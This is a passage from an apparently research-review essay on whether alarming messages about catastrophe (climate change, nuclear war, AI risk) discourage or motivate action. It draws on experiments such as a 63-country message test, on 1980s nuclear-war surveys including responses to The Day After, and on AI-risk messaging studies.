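A different problem with the first experiment is that its two articles differed both in how frightening they were and in whether they offered a remedy. The extended parallel process model would predict better results from the solutions article even if fear were harmless, because that article gave readers more reason to think that something would work. The result supports mentioning solutions, but it doesn't show that climate communicators should tone down their descriptions of the danger.

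It also isn't evidence of fatalism, because a student who decides that scientists are exaggerating has lowered her estimate of the risk. She needs better evidence of the danger, whereas a fatalist needs evidence that action works.

### News of progress and complacency

In 2014 global carbon emissions did not grow, for the first time in 40 years. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) asked whether hearing about this kind of progress would encourage people. In their main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about how fast the world was reducing emissions.

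Compared with the pessimistic message, the optimistic one made people feel less at risk and less distressed, and it motivated them less to fight climate change. Hornsey and Fielding had considered that good news might make people feel more able to help or might make them complacent, and the results supported only the second prediction.

News of progress is evidence both that the danger is smaller than people feared and that efforts to reduce it work. These readers seem to have drawn only the first conclusion. A lower risk estimate therefore doesn't necessarily make a problem seem more tractable, and someone who replaces a 95% figure with a 20% one may have to explain separately why work would help.

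Other experiments have changed only how a message ends. In one, 200 Americans read the same climate article with either an optimistic or a pessimistic ending. In another, 449 watched a video in which only the last six seconds differed, then read a short text with a matching ending. Even the pessimistic ending left open the possibility of turning things around. On a scale from 0 to 7, people who saw the pessimistic ending rated the danger from global warming higher than those who saw the optimistic one, at 5.66 versus 5.20 in the first experiment and 5.56 versus 5.17 in the second. Both differences are a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, and chance could explain the first. People also found the pessimistic versions more emotionally intense. These results suggest that a bleak ending makes a danger seem larger, but neither experiment measured action.

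Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope?*, pooled research on hope and climate engagement and found that messages designed to raise hope increased engagement by 0.08 standard deviations on average. The benefit was tiny, but it is evidence against the view that hope usually backfires.

Hornsey and Fielding's optimistic message was that emissions were already under better control, which might suggest that the problem was solving itself. A hopeful message can instead be about what people can do, which has a different implication. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* reports a randomized trial of short "selfie" videos, in which positive videos made adolescents more hopeful and gave them a greater sense that they could act. The least hopeful group had watched something unrelated to climate change, so even a gloomy climate video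 may discourage people less than the impression that nobody cares.

Messages about solutions may still reduce some of the urgency that comes from fear. *Is There Any Hope?* compared climate news stories about causes and impacts with stories about action, in an experiment with a national sample. The action stories raised hope, but their text also reduced fear and anger. A communicator who wants people to be both alarmed and hopeful probably has to give them reasons for both.

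Most of the early experiments used text or still pictures, and *Climate of hope or doom and gloom?* (Ettinger, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes the results of these experiments as mixed. Ettinger and colleagues used online videos instead, because more people were getting their climate information that way. Small experiments with different messages, audiences and outcomes are hard to compare. A single large experiment that tests many messages in the same way avoids much of this difficulty.

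### The 63-country test

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They collected proposals from behavioural scientists around the world and chose eleven messages or exercises. Each participant received one of these, except those in the control group, who read a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. Each group had about 5,000 people, compared with about 50 per group in Feinberg and Willer's first experiment.

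One of the eleven was deliberately written in a "doom and gloom" style. People first rated how hopeful, anxious, helpless or guilty they felt about climate change. They then read an illustrated text saying that it was happening faster, and would do more damage, than scientists had previously thought. The text focused on how bad the consequences would be rather than on the chance of avoiding them. It told readers who feared for polar bears and coastlines that they were "barely scratching the surface" of what might happen within a young adult's lifetime. People rated their emotions again at the end.

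Vlasceanu and colleagues measured four outcomes. They asked people how accurate they found four statements, such as "Climate change is a global emergency", and how strongly they supported nine policies, including carbon taxes and better public transport. They also asked whether people would share a fact about climate change on social media. People could also earn up to eight real trees by doing a tedious task. For each tree, they had to search a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit.

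| Outcome | Effect of the frightening message | Most effective of the eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | None on average | Making climate change feel close to home (+2.3 points out of 100) |
| Support for climate policies | None on average | Writing a letter to a future adult (+2.6 points out of 100) |
| Willingness to share information | 12.1% more sharing | The frightening message |
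| Trees planted | Fewer trees | None did better than the control |

The result for belief counts against a general version of Feinberg and Willer's claim. If dire messages usually made people doubt climate change, the effect should have shown up in a sample this large. But most participants were already convinced, with an average belief of about 86 out of 100. Among people whose initial belief was between 0 and about 65, the frightening message reduced support for climate policies, so dire messages may still backfire with sceptical audiences.

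The 12.1% increase in willingness to share is several times the size of the best effects on belief and policy support, and it extended even to people who mostly doubted climate change. But participants only said whether they were willing to post, and the result leaves out the third who didn't use social media. The doom message also made people more willing to share a simple solution, not a frightening message. The post said that giving up meat and dairy at two out of three meals could cut food-related emissions by 60%, and called this an easy way to help.

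### Why sharing rose while tree planting fell

Helplessness is an obvious explanation for the fall in tree planting. Someone who has just read about drowned cities may see little point in earning up to eight trees, but may still think it worth telling other people, because millions of people might be able to solve a problem that is too large for one. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that individual efforts can seem futile next to such a large problem. In a commentary published by Resilience, members of the team went further and warned of "very serious downsides to doomerism".

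The results for other messages make this explanation less convincing. Three more of the eleven appeared to reduce tree planting. One made climate change feel close to home, which could be alarming. But the other two were an invitation to work with fellow citizens and a letter in which people described their own efforts to protect the planet. Neither seems likely to cause despair, and the letter increased policy support more than any other message.

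These four took the longest to complete. The invitation to work together, for example, came with 15 questions about the flier. Online survey takers have limited patience, and those who had already spent several minutes reading and writing may have wanted to finish. Tiredness hardly affected the sharing question, which took one click, but each tree required another page of numbers.

When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent on each message, five of the eleven messages increased tree planting. The frightening message was not among them, and some of the negative effects remained. The analysis was exploratory and can't fully isolate the effect of time, because the people who spent longest on a message may also have been the most conscientious. But it suggests that the original comparison put longer messages at a disadvantage.

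In all twelve groups, people who had agreed to share something planted more trees than those who hadn't. This doesn't support another possible explanation, that sharers felt they had done their part and so might plant fewer trees. It doesn't rule that out either, because people who care about climate change are likely to both share and plant.

Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, removed the time problem by using an additional task in which working took no longer than resting. They gave it to 3,055 of the participants, from six countries. On each of 24 trials, people chose between resting for ten seconds and clicking on boxes for the same time, which earned a larger donation to charity if they clicked enough boxes. They adjusted the required number of clicks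 to each person's ability. Half of the trials benefited a charity that reduces carbon emissions, and the other half one that provides food.

In the control group, people worked more often for the food charity. This preference disappeared among people who read the frightening message, and choices to work for the climate rose by about 3% relative to choices to work for food. Making climate change feel close to home had a similar effect, even though it had appeared to reduce tree planting in the full sample. If these messages had made people feel helpless about the climate, they should have become less willing to work for it than for food.

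The evidence from this task is also limited. A relative increase can come from people working less for the food charity instead of more for the climate one. Cutler and colleagues also used a model to estimate how much each person discounts a donation because of the effort it requires. Some messages raised motivation by that measure, but the frightening one did not. With eleven messages tested separately and about 250 people in each group, one of the smaller effects could easily be due to chance.

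The drop in tree planting is weak evidence that alarming messages make people give up. Nobody in the main experiment answered a question about whether planting trees would help, and just before the task everyone had read that it was one of the best ways to combat climate change. The increase in sharing is better supported, but sharing takes little effort, so campaigners who judged a frightening forecast by how many people reposted it would learn very little about whether anyone was prepared to work on the problem.

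### Letters and games from a bad future

Facts about climate change often fail to change what people do. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, another large comparison of messages, found that telling people the size of their carbon footprint didn't motivate them, although environmental agencies widely promote this feedback. Several researchers have tried vivid stories instead.

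*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested letters written by an AI model on 1,654 American parents. All the parents read about two versions of 2050, one in which the world had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. Some read a formal report. Others read a letter from an imaginary person living in 2050, or from their own child as an adult, with details based on the child's real name, age and location.

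Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for people in 2050, by 0.63 and 0.54 points, but had no detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies (−0.01 and −0.05 on a seven-point scale, with margins of error of about 0.2). Parents who read the letters were three or four percentage points more likely to give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, but the difference was well within the range of chance. A letter from one's own child worked no better than a letter from a stranger.

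The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 and 0.30 points on a seven-point scale. This rating is closer to perceived tractability than most measures in climate experiments, because the good future was the one in which most of the public supported climate policies. Parents who thought that future more likely also tended to support the policies more. Empathy may therefore have raised support while pessimism about success lowered it, leaving no overall change. Powdthavee and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance and treat it cautiously.

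Another reason for caution is that the analysis left out anyone who didn't read both futures, and the letter groups ended up much smaller than the report group (515 and 480 people against 659). The parents who finished both letters may have been unusually patient or interested. If so, the letters might do even less for parents in general, though these parents' reactions may also have differed in ways that hid a benefit.

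In *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour*, Muradova and Beauvais (2025) used an online game, about 20 minutes long, set in a bleak future a century from now. The player faces floods, fires, drought, coastal erosion and food shortages, makes choices in each disaster, and eventually reaches "game over" before starting again in another region. The researchers tested the game on 1,738 people in the United Kingdom and 1,290 in the United States, and compared it with a fantasy game about an aspiring hero.

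British players of the climate game felt more empathy, by about a quarter of the full scale, and more sadness, guilt and helplessness. In both countries, the game did little to change beliefs, support for policies or willingness to sign a climate petition. Petition signing didn't fall much, though it should have if feeling helpless reliably stopped people from acting. Nor did it rise much, even though losing to one disaster after another might have been expected to make the danger feel urgent.

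The British players did become more willing to discuss climate change in future, which fits the 63-country finding that an upsetting experience made people readier to talk. Effort can't be the whole explanation, though, because signing a petition takes little more effort than promising to have a conversation. People may talk about something frightening partly because they want company or reassurance, which they can want without believing the problem can be solved.

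### Messages that say it is too late

Most alarming climate messages at least imply that success is still possible, but a few experiments have tested messages that don't. In the largest experiment on how climate appeals end, 1,115 Americans read and watched an appeal with an optimistic, pessimistic or fatalistic ending. The pessimistic ending still allowed for a recovery, while the fatalistic one suggested that it was too late for one. Participants then rated the statement "I believe my actions have an influence on climate change" on a four-point scale.

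Average agreement was about the same in all three groups (p = 0.76), so telling people that it was too late did not appear to make them feel less effective. Despite this result, the researchers argued that both bleak endings can strengthen people's belief in their own influence by stirring their emotions. Their evidence was that people who found the appeal more intense agreed more with the statement, but this is a correlation, and those people may have cared more about climate change to begin with.

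The result is less reassuring given how people understood the endings. On average, they rated the optimistic ending 4.52 for positivity, the pessimistic one 3.36 and the fatalistic one 2.98, so the fatalistic ending seemed only slightly bleaker to them than the pessimistic one. They may not have noticed or believed the claim that it was too late. The last few lines of an appeal are also unlikely to change long-held views about whether one's actions matter. A forecast from a trusted expert, repeated over months, could have a much larger effect.

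Yip, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *I Get Knocked Down but I Get Up Again*, told 377 American supporters of climate action about either a success or a failure. The news was about a specific campaign around COP28, the 2023 United Nations climate summit, for some participants and about the climate movement as a whole for others. Yip and colleagues expected the two kinds of news to have different effects, because a single defeat can make committed supporters angry and more determined, while the failure of an entire movement can make the situation look permanent.

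Before giving people the news, Yip and colleagues measured *autonomous motivation*, the extent to which people support a cause because it matters to them personally rather than out of guilt or social pressure. People with more of it identified more strongly with the movement afterwards, and this link was strongest among those who had heard about the specific failure. In two earlier Australian studies, one on the 2017 marriage equality vote and one on various social causes, the link was about as strong after failure as after success. The climate result therefore refines the theory, but it needs to be replicated. It also concerns how much people identified with the movement, which is quite different from what they did for it.

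A P(doom) of 95% resembles the news about the whole movement more than the news about one summit. A campaigner who loses a vote can blame the timing or the opposition and try again next year, but someone given an estimate that already accounts for every future campaign has fewer such excuses. If Yip and colleagues are right, even people who care deeply about the cause would find such an estimate harder to dismiss.

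## Surveys of hope, despair and action on climate change and nuclear war

An experiment that shows people a bleak message for a few minutes can't easily give them a settled belief that a catastrophe is unstoppable. Surveys can compare people who already hold that belief with people who don't, and on climate change, those who hold it generally report doing less. Nuclear war is the closest earlier case of a human-made threat to civilization. In the 1980s, people who campaigned against it differed from others more in thinking they could prevent it than in how likely they thought it was.

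### Why a correlation can't settle the matter

Suppose a survey finds that people who think it is too late to stop climate change rarely write to politicians or attend protests. Despair may have discouraged them from acting, but it is also possible that they never wanted to act and came to believe that action is useless because this excused their inaction.

Activism can also change how people feel. At one climate march, researchers asked dozens of participants what made them hopeful that global warming could be reduced. Some mentioned particular policies and actions. Others had felt no hope until they arrived and saw how many people shared their concern. Others had no hope and marched out of a sense of duty. A survey the next day would probably find more hope among the marchers than among people who stayed at home, but some of the marchers became hopeful because they marched.

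Campaigning might make some people gloomier, since campaigners probably spend more time than most reading about the danger. Despair could then be common among activists even if it discourages action.

Probability estimates have the same problem. The psychologist Susan Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and noted that activism could raise or lower these estimates. Activists who often imagine a nuclear war may come to think it more likely, while those who believe in their own campaign may think it has lowered the odds.

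Something else could also cause both hope and action. For example, a person with politically active friends may hear more encouraging news and be invited to more protests. Repeated surveys of the same people can at least check whether they become less active after losing hope, but such surveys are rare. Geiger and colleagues found 22 purely correlational studies of hope and climate engagement, all of which measured both at a single point in time.

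Most of the climate results below are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. If two traits follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.2, someone who is above average on one has a 56% chance of being above average on the other. The chance is 63% if the correlation is 0.4.

### Fatalism about climate change

The broadest evidence comes from a 2019 analysis of two international surveys, representing more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. The analysis distinguished the belief that climate change is dangerous from the belief that it is unstoppable. People who saw more danger were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address climate change. People who thought it was unstoppable were less likely to do either, and this belief also affected how strongly perceived danger was associated with action.

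We would expect this if a greater danger motivates people unless they conclude that nothing can be done about it. But people can call climate change unstoppable for very different reasons. Some think it is too late to prevent a disaster, while others think the climate changes naturally and always has.

Two American surveys from 2013 suggest that the second kind of fatalist is common. In April, researchers asked 674 people who believed in global warming what, if anything, made them doubt it could be reduced. Among those who answered, 25% said people didn't care enough or had other priorities, and 18% mentioned greed or money. Another 10% said it was in the hands of God or nature. Only 6% said it was too late.

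In December, the researchers turned these answers into statements and asked a new sample of 1,310 people how much they agreed with each. They also asked how likely people were to take 14 political actions, such as signing a petition, if someone they liked and respected asked them to. The table shows how four kinds of belief correlated with these intentions and with support for six climate policies.

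| Belief | Example | Correlation with intended action | Correlation with policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| False hope | Nature will take care of the problem | −0.43 | −0.44 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Fatalistic doubt | Humans can't fight Mother Nature, or it is already too late | −0.43 | −0.40 |

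The correlations for fatalistic doubt are among the largest in the table, but they aren't strong evidence that despair stops people from acting. Fatalistic doubt had a correlation of 0.64 with false hope. Many of the people who said that humans couldn't affect the climate also said that there was no need to worry about it. They are closer to someone whose P(doom) is zero than to someone whose P(doom) is 95%. The scale combined their answers with those of people who thought it was too late, so the result shows little about people who are frightened and see no way out.

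Constructive doubt is closer to the pessimism of people who warn about catastrophe, because it is doubt about whether people will act, not whether they can. Undark cites this research in its defence of climate pessimism. The correlations are positive but small, so they are better evidence that this kind of pessimism does no harm than that it does much good.

People with more constructive hope tended to have slightly more constructive doubt, and hope was more strongly associated with intended action among people with more doubt. The people most willing to act therefore thought that humanity could solve the problem and that most people weren't doing enough, and someone with a high P(doom) could hold both views.

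### What people are hopeful about

Geiger and colleagues' meta-analysis found that messages designed to raise hope had a tiny average effect. It also covers 39 studies that measured how hopeful people already were. In those studies, more hopeful people were slightly more engaged with climate change, with an average correlation of 0.18, but the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.35 to 0.63.

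Much of this variation depended on what the hope was about. Hope about climate change in general had a correlation of only 0.13 with engagement, compared with 0.26 for hope about a particular goal or solution and 0.40 for hope about actions people could take themselves. Hope based on the idea that climate change isn't serious, or will solve itself, had a correlation of −0.40.

Of these kinds of hope, general hope about climate change is the closest to a low P(doom), and it has the weakest link to engagement. This suggests that campaigners would gain little by persuading people that things will probably turn out well. Hope about one's own actions has a stronger link to engagement, but this may be because people who already plan to act feel more hopeful about acting. Someone who already plans to join a protest, for example, is likely to feel hopeful when asked to think about protesting.

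There is also some evidence that hope doesn't itself motivate people to act. Geiger and colleagues describe research in which the positive correlation between hope and engagement disappeared, or even became negative, when the researchers controlled for efficacy. A person who thinks a campaign can succeed may feel hopeful and join it without the hope causing the decision. The experiments fit this explanation. Apart from one outlier, those that raised hope the most did not raise engagement the most.

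Geiger and colleagues looked for signs that engagement produces hope and found weak evidence against it, but they consider the question open. Activists could help answer it because they have the most experience of how campaigning affects a person's outlook, but only one of the 46 studies surveyed climate activists.

### Young people who say humanity is doomed

Surveys of young people have found far more pessimism than the 2013 American surveys did. In May and June 2021, Hickman, Marks and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries for *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government* (2021). They asked "Does climate change make you think any of the following?" The statements listed included "Humanity is doomed".

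About 56% answered yes, 41% no, and the rest preferred not to say. Agreement was highest in India (74%) and the Philippines (73%) and lowest in Nigeria (42%) and Finland (43%). It was 46% in the United States and 51% in the United Kingdom. These figures are very high for a statement that, taken literally, means a P(doom) close to 100%.

Many respondents can't have taken "humanity is doomed" literally. In India, 74% said that climate change made them think this, but 46% said that it made them feel optimistic, so at least a fifth must have said yes to both. The same is true in the Philippines. Hickman and colleagues asked whether climate change made people *think* that humanity is doomed, and somebody who has the thought on a bad day can truthfully say yes. Respondents also couldn't answer "perhaps". The researchers acknowledge that yes-or-no questions can exaggerate agreement, though they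 hoped that the third option would reduce this.

The answers about governments also suggest that many of these young people were not fatalists. About 65% said governments were failing young people across the world, and only 31% said governments were doing enough to avoid a climate catastrophe. Blaming a government for failing to prevent a catastrophe makes little sense if nobody could prevent it. The 56% who said they felt powerless may still have believed that more powerful people could act.

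Hickman and colleagues measured distress but not action. More than 45% of respondents said that their feelings about climate change had a negative effect on their daily lives, which is serious in itself. But the survey doesn't show whether the 56% did any less about climate change than the 41%, so it doesn't prove that frightening forecasts have stopped young people from acting.

### How the public saw nuclear war

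In the early 1980s, ordinary Americans gave estimates of the risk of nuclear war that would count as a high P(doom) today. According to Fiske, people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war within their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. In effect, the average person saw a roughly one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

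Most respondents seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing to prevent it. About 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, but few wrote to a politician, signed a petition, or joined or gave money to an antinuclear group. Fiske compares them to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying and believed she couldn't change the odds. She preferred treatment to no treatment, but rarely thought about her illness and carried on with her normal life.

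Psychologists at the time often explained this calm as denial or numbness, a way of suppressing unbearable fear. Fiske was sceptical, because most people do little about any political issue beyond voting, so their inaction on nuclear war needs no special explanation. People also doubted that ordinary citizens could influence nuclear policy, and they may have been right. Fiske argues that if activism would really have no effect, staying calm and inactive isn't irrational, however terrible the danger. Researchers who worried about nuclear war may have been too ready to assume that everyone else was secretly terrified.

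The American public of the 1980s therefore shows that a high perceived risk is not enough to make people act. The high risk may not have discouraged them, though, because they might have done just as little if they had put the chance of war at 5%.

### Activists, survivalists and everyone else

Comparing active people with everyone else is more informative. In 1983, Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw published a study of antinuclear activists, survivalists and the general public. Survivalists prepare to live through a war by building shelters, storing food and planning how to evacuate. The table combines Tyler and McGraw's findings with others in Fiske's review.

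| Group | How likely is nuclear war? | Can citizens prevent it? | Could they survive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | One in three to one in two, in local surveys | No | No |
| Antinuclear activists | More likely than others think, in two of three studies | Yes | No |
| Survivalists | Relatively likely, though one study disagrees | No | Yes |

Activists differed from the public most consistently in thinking that nuclear war was preventable. Fiske cites six studies in which they had a stronger sense of political efficacy, the belief that citizens working together can influence the government. The evidence is mixed on whether activists and the public differed in how likely they thought war was, and Fiske considers the question unresolved. Where there was a difference, activists thought war more likely, the opposite of what we would expect if high estimates usually drove people away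 from activism.

Survivalists had given up on preventing war but still prepared to survive it. Each group worked on what it thought it could change. Survivalists also reported little worry, although they thought war was likely. Their example offers little comfort to someone who expects human extinction, because storing food would not help.

The psychologists Sharon Wolf, Larry Gregory and Walter Stephan tested the same ideas with protection motivation theory, which health researchers had developed for risks like smoking. Fiske reports that people had stronger intentions to join antinuclear activities if they thought that nuclear war was very likely and would be very severe. Intentions were also stronger among people who felt politically capable and believed that political action works. A person could believe both that war was likely and that political action works by thinking that war was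 likely unless citizens acted.

Fiske came to a similar conclusion in *People's reactions to nuclear war* (1987), adding that activists also thought about nuclear war much more often than other people, for several minutes a day. They pictured it in detail, with burning buildings and people screaming, while most people imagined it in abstract terms, such as "utter destruction".

It is less clear that believing in prevention made people activists. Activists also tended to take part in other political causes, felt more in control of their lives, and had friends and relatives who approved of their involvement. A confident person with supportive friends might have joined the movement whatever the odds of success, and then picked up the belief that campaigns work from fellow members. Many of the studies in Fiske's review were unpublished papers or conference talks, so other researchers had had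 little chance to check them.

### Worry without despair

Several studies of attitudes to nuclear war suggest that worry and hopelessness are different, so frightened people need not be the least active. According to Powell's master's thesis, Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman analysed surveys of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984 and found that what others called "nuclear anxiety" was two things with different patterns of answers. *Nuclear concern* meant worrying often about the risk of war, and *nuclear despair* meant expecting nuclear or biological annihilation. A student could have either without the other.

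*The possibility of nuclear war*, a dissertation on how Americans coped with the threat, found more distress among people who thought nuclear war was likely. People who believed citizens could reduce the danger were also more distressed, at least on some measures, which would be odd if distress came mainly from helplessness. People who think they can prevent a war may feel responsible for doing so, or campaigning may keep the danger on their minds. The participants were better educated than most Americans, and the dissertation advises caution about the results.

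Fatalists also differed in how they responded to their belief. In one preliminary survey that Fiske describes, some people thought nuclear war was quite possible and couldn't be prevented, and concluded that they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. Others thought war was likely and that they should enjoy themselves while they could. A third group, the "romanticists", trusted that human goodness would prevent a war and hardly thought about it. They resemble the Americans who expected nature to take care of global warming.

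Fear may also affect different people differently. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a dissertation from the University of Connecticut, found that arousing fear increased activism among women and reduced it among men. Denial and a sense of power over political events both directly affected what people intended to do. Averaging the responses of men and women would have hidden the difference between them, though the difference needs replication before anyone relies on it.

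### *The Day After*

In November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack and its aftermath. More than 80 million Americans watched it. Dozens of researchers measured the same beliefs before and after the broadcast, while most surveys of hope and despair have no such comparison around a frightening event.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. The second time, people thought more about nuclear war and felt less able to help prevent it. They gave themselves a lower chance of surviving a war and had less desire to survive one. Schofield and Pavelchak describe these reactions as depressive. But people were more likely than before to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had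 watched the film.

This combination is hard to reconcile with the view that people act only when they feel effective. Protection motivation theory can accommodate it if perceived threat rose by more than perceived efficacy fell. In Rogers's original formula, a hypothetical 10% fall in efficacy and 20% rise in perceived threat would together increase motivation by 8%, so a message could make people feel less capable but more willing to act.

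The survey had no comparison group that had missed the publicity. News programmes, politicians and campaigners had argued about the film for weeks, and many of the changes appeared in both viewers and non-viewers. The results therefore reflect the effect of the national controversy more than that of the film.

Other researchers found less change. Fiske reviewed more than a dozen studies of the film in 1986, including earlier reports by Schofield and Pavelchak, and concluded that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense of political efficacy or on how likely they thought war was. Schofield and Pavelchak reported effects on both in a 1989 paper. The studies differed in their questions, samples and timing, so the fall in efficacy may be real but too small or too brief for most of them to detect.

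The evidence on behaviour is more consistent and suggests that the film did not start a movement. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, conducted random national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. They found no change in views about weapons or nuclear war. They also checked communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not mobilized a new campaign. The one surprising change was a rise in support for President Reagan.

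Fiske reports that some viewers of *The Day After* rang a toll-free antinuclear number and contacted groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, but mostly to ask for information. Within several weeks, people were thinking less about nuclear war. The film showed the consequences of a nuclear war in detail but did not address whether political action could prevent one, so viewers whose concern it had raised had to find something to do on their own. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a film that mobilized the public, but the surveys support that only if stated intentions and requests for information count as mobilization.

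### Where the climate and nuclear research agree

In research on both climate change and nuclear war, people who see a greater danger tend to be at least as willing to act as those who see a smaller one. This is true of perceived danger in the 48-country climate analysis and of perceived likelihood in Wolf, Gregory and Stephan's research. Neither body of research gives much support to the idea that a high risk estimate is discouraging in itself.

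Both literatures also link action to the belief that people can do something about the problem. Antinuclear activists thought that citizens could prevent a nuclear war, and people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less willing to change their behaviour or pay. But many Americans in the 1980s expected nuclear war to kill them and saw no way to stop it, while many climate fatalists in 2013 thought there was little to fear. Only the first group resembles someone who accepts a very high P(doom) and despairs, and it was so large that its inaction is hard to distinguish from ordinary political apathy.

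A campaign that convinces people a catastrophe is preventable would probably recruit fewer of them than the surveys suggest. If activists are confident partly because they have spent years among other activists, giving a stranger the same confidence may not turn them into an activist. The surveys around *The Day After* also show that differences between people can be a poor guide to how one person will change. People with a stronger sense of efficacy were generally more willing to act, but Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents' intentions to act rose when their sense of efficacy fell.

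## Experiments with messages about catastrophe from AI

Few experiments have tested how people respond to warnings about AI catastrophe, and most measured beliefs or support for policies rather than action. Frightening messages about AI generally made people see more danger without making them less willing to act. But no published experiment seems to have compared how a moderate P(doom) and a very high one affect what people do.

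### Fearful and hopeful articles

A master's dissertation at the University of Oxford provides the most direct comparison of frightening and hopeful messages. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful article about AI, a hopeful one, one that moved from fear to hope, or no article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only these risks, while the hopeful one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them.

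The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among readers of the fearful article, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which may have reduced its effect.

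The fearful article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three articles could easily be due to chance. These readers were less frightened, and more frightened people tended to support regulation more, but the hopeful article seems to have made up for this partly by convincing people that regulation would work.

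That belief is very close to perceived tractability, so this is some of the most relevant evidence on AI. However, the student randomly assigned articles, not beliefs about regulation. Someone who already wants an agency is likely to say it would be effective, whatever they have just read.

Both the fearful and the hopeful articles made people slightly more likely to say they would look for information about AI risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. Stronger emotions of either kind correlated with stronger intentions. Frightening climate messages also made people more willing to talk, so the effect may be fairly general.

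The student urged caution about all of these results. The paper was a first study of this kind, written over one summer, and it tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. It used only one article for each emotional tone, so another difference between the articles could explain the results. The fearful article also left open the possibility of preventing a catastrophe, but a reader given a P(doom) of 95% might not infer that prevention is possible.

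### The message test in which extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues reached a more discouraging conclusion about warnings of extinction. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to learn which messages would best move people to act on AI, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician.

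Jobs ranked first among the themes, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the weakest or second-weakest theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method has an advantage over asking people to rate each message, because they can't give everything a high score. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking of these messages is unlikely to be due to chance. But the ranking is only relative, because participants had to call some messages the least compelling whether they found all 18 motivating or none. The study had no control group and did not give participants an actual petition to sign.

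Three messages are also a small sample of what campaigners could say about a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that left someone unsure what was real. Without that message, people picked the theme as most compelling about as often as least compelling. A different set of warnings about extinction might have done better or worse.

Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy, campaigning and policy, and want public pressure for AI regulation. They therefore have an interest in finding messages that mobilize people, but no obvious reason to play down extinction, which they consider a real danger. They propose starting with harms people already care about and using the resulting pressure to win rules, such as mandatory safety testing, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. This may be difficult, because people in their own focus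 groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The ranking may also be a poor guide to recruiting people for safety work. Trippenbach and colleagues note that early warnings of mortal danger moved members of the AI safety community, themselves included, to act, and suggest that such people are unusual. A message that doesn't interest most of the public could still be the best way to reach the few who would change careers in response.

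### Explanations for the weakness of extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues' main explanation is that people avoid reminders of their own death. According to *terror management theory*, such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and worldview, so they may dismiss a message like "everyone dies" instead of acting on it.

The health research gives this explanation little support. Warnings that mentioned death did not reliably backfire in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, even where the theory predicted they would. The ranking of AI messages doesn't fit the theory well either. Weapons of mass destruction presumably remind people of death, yet that theme came third, ahead of inequality and mental health. Children were the second-strongest theme, and focus group participants discussing it kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Trippenbach and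 colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to warnings about AI.

They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The second idea better fits the success of the messages about jobs and children. However, making a danger feel personal doesn't always change what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with an AI system about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. One experiment concerned cuts to science funding and the other cyberattacks on satellites. Compared with reading a story by an expert, writing one made both problems feel closer by nearly the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But it changed policy attitudes by only 0.16 standard deviations for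 science funding, compared with 0.54 for satellites. Some of that gap may come from the different questions in the two experiments.

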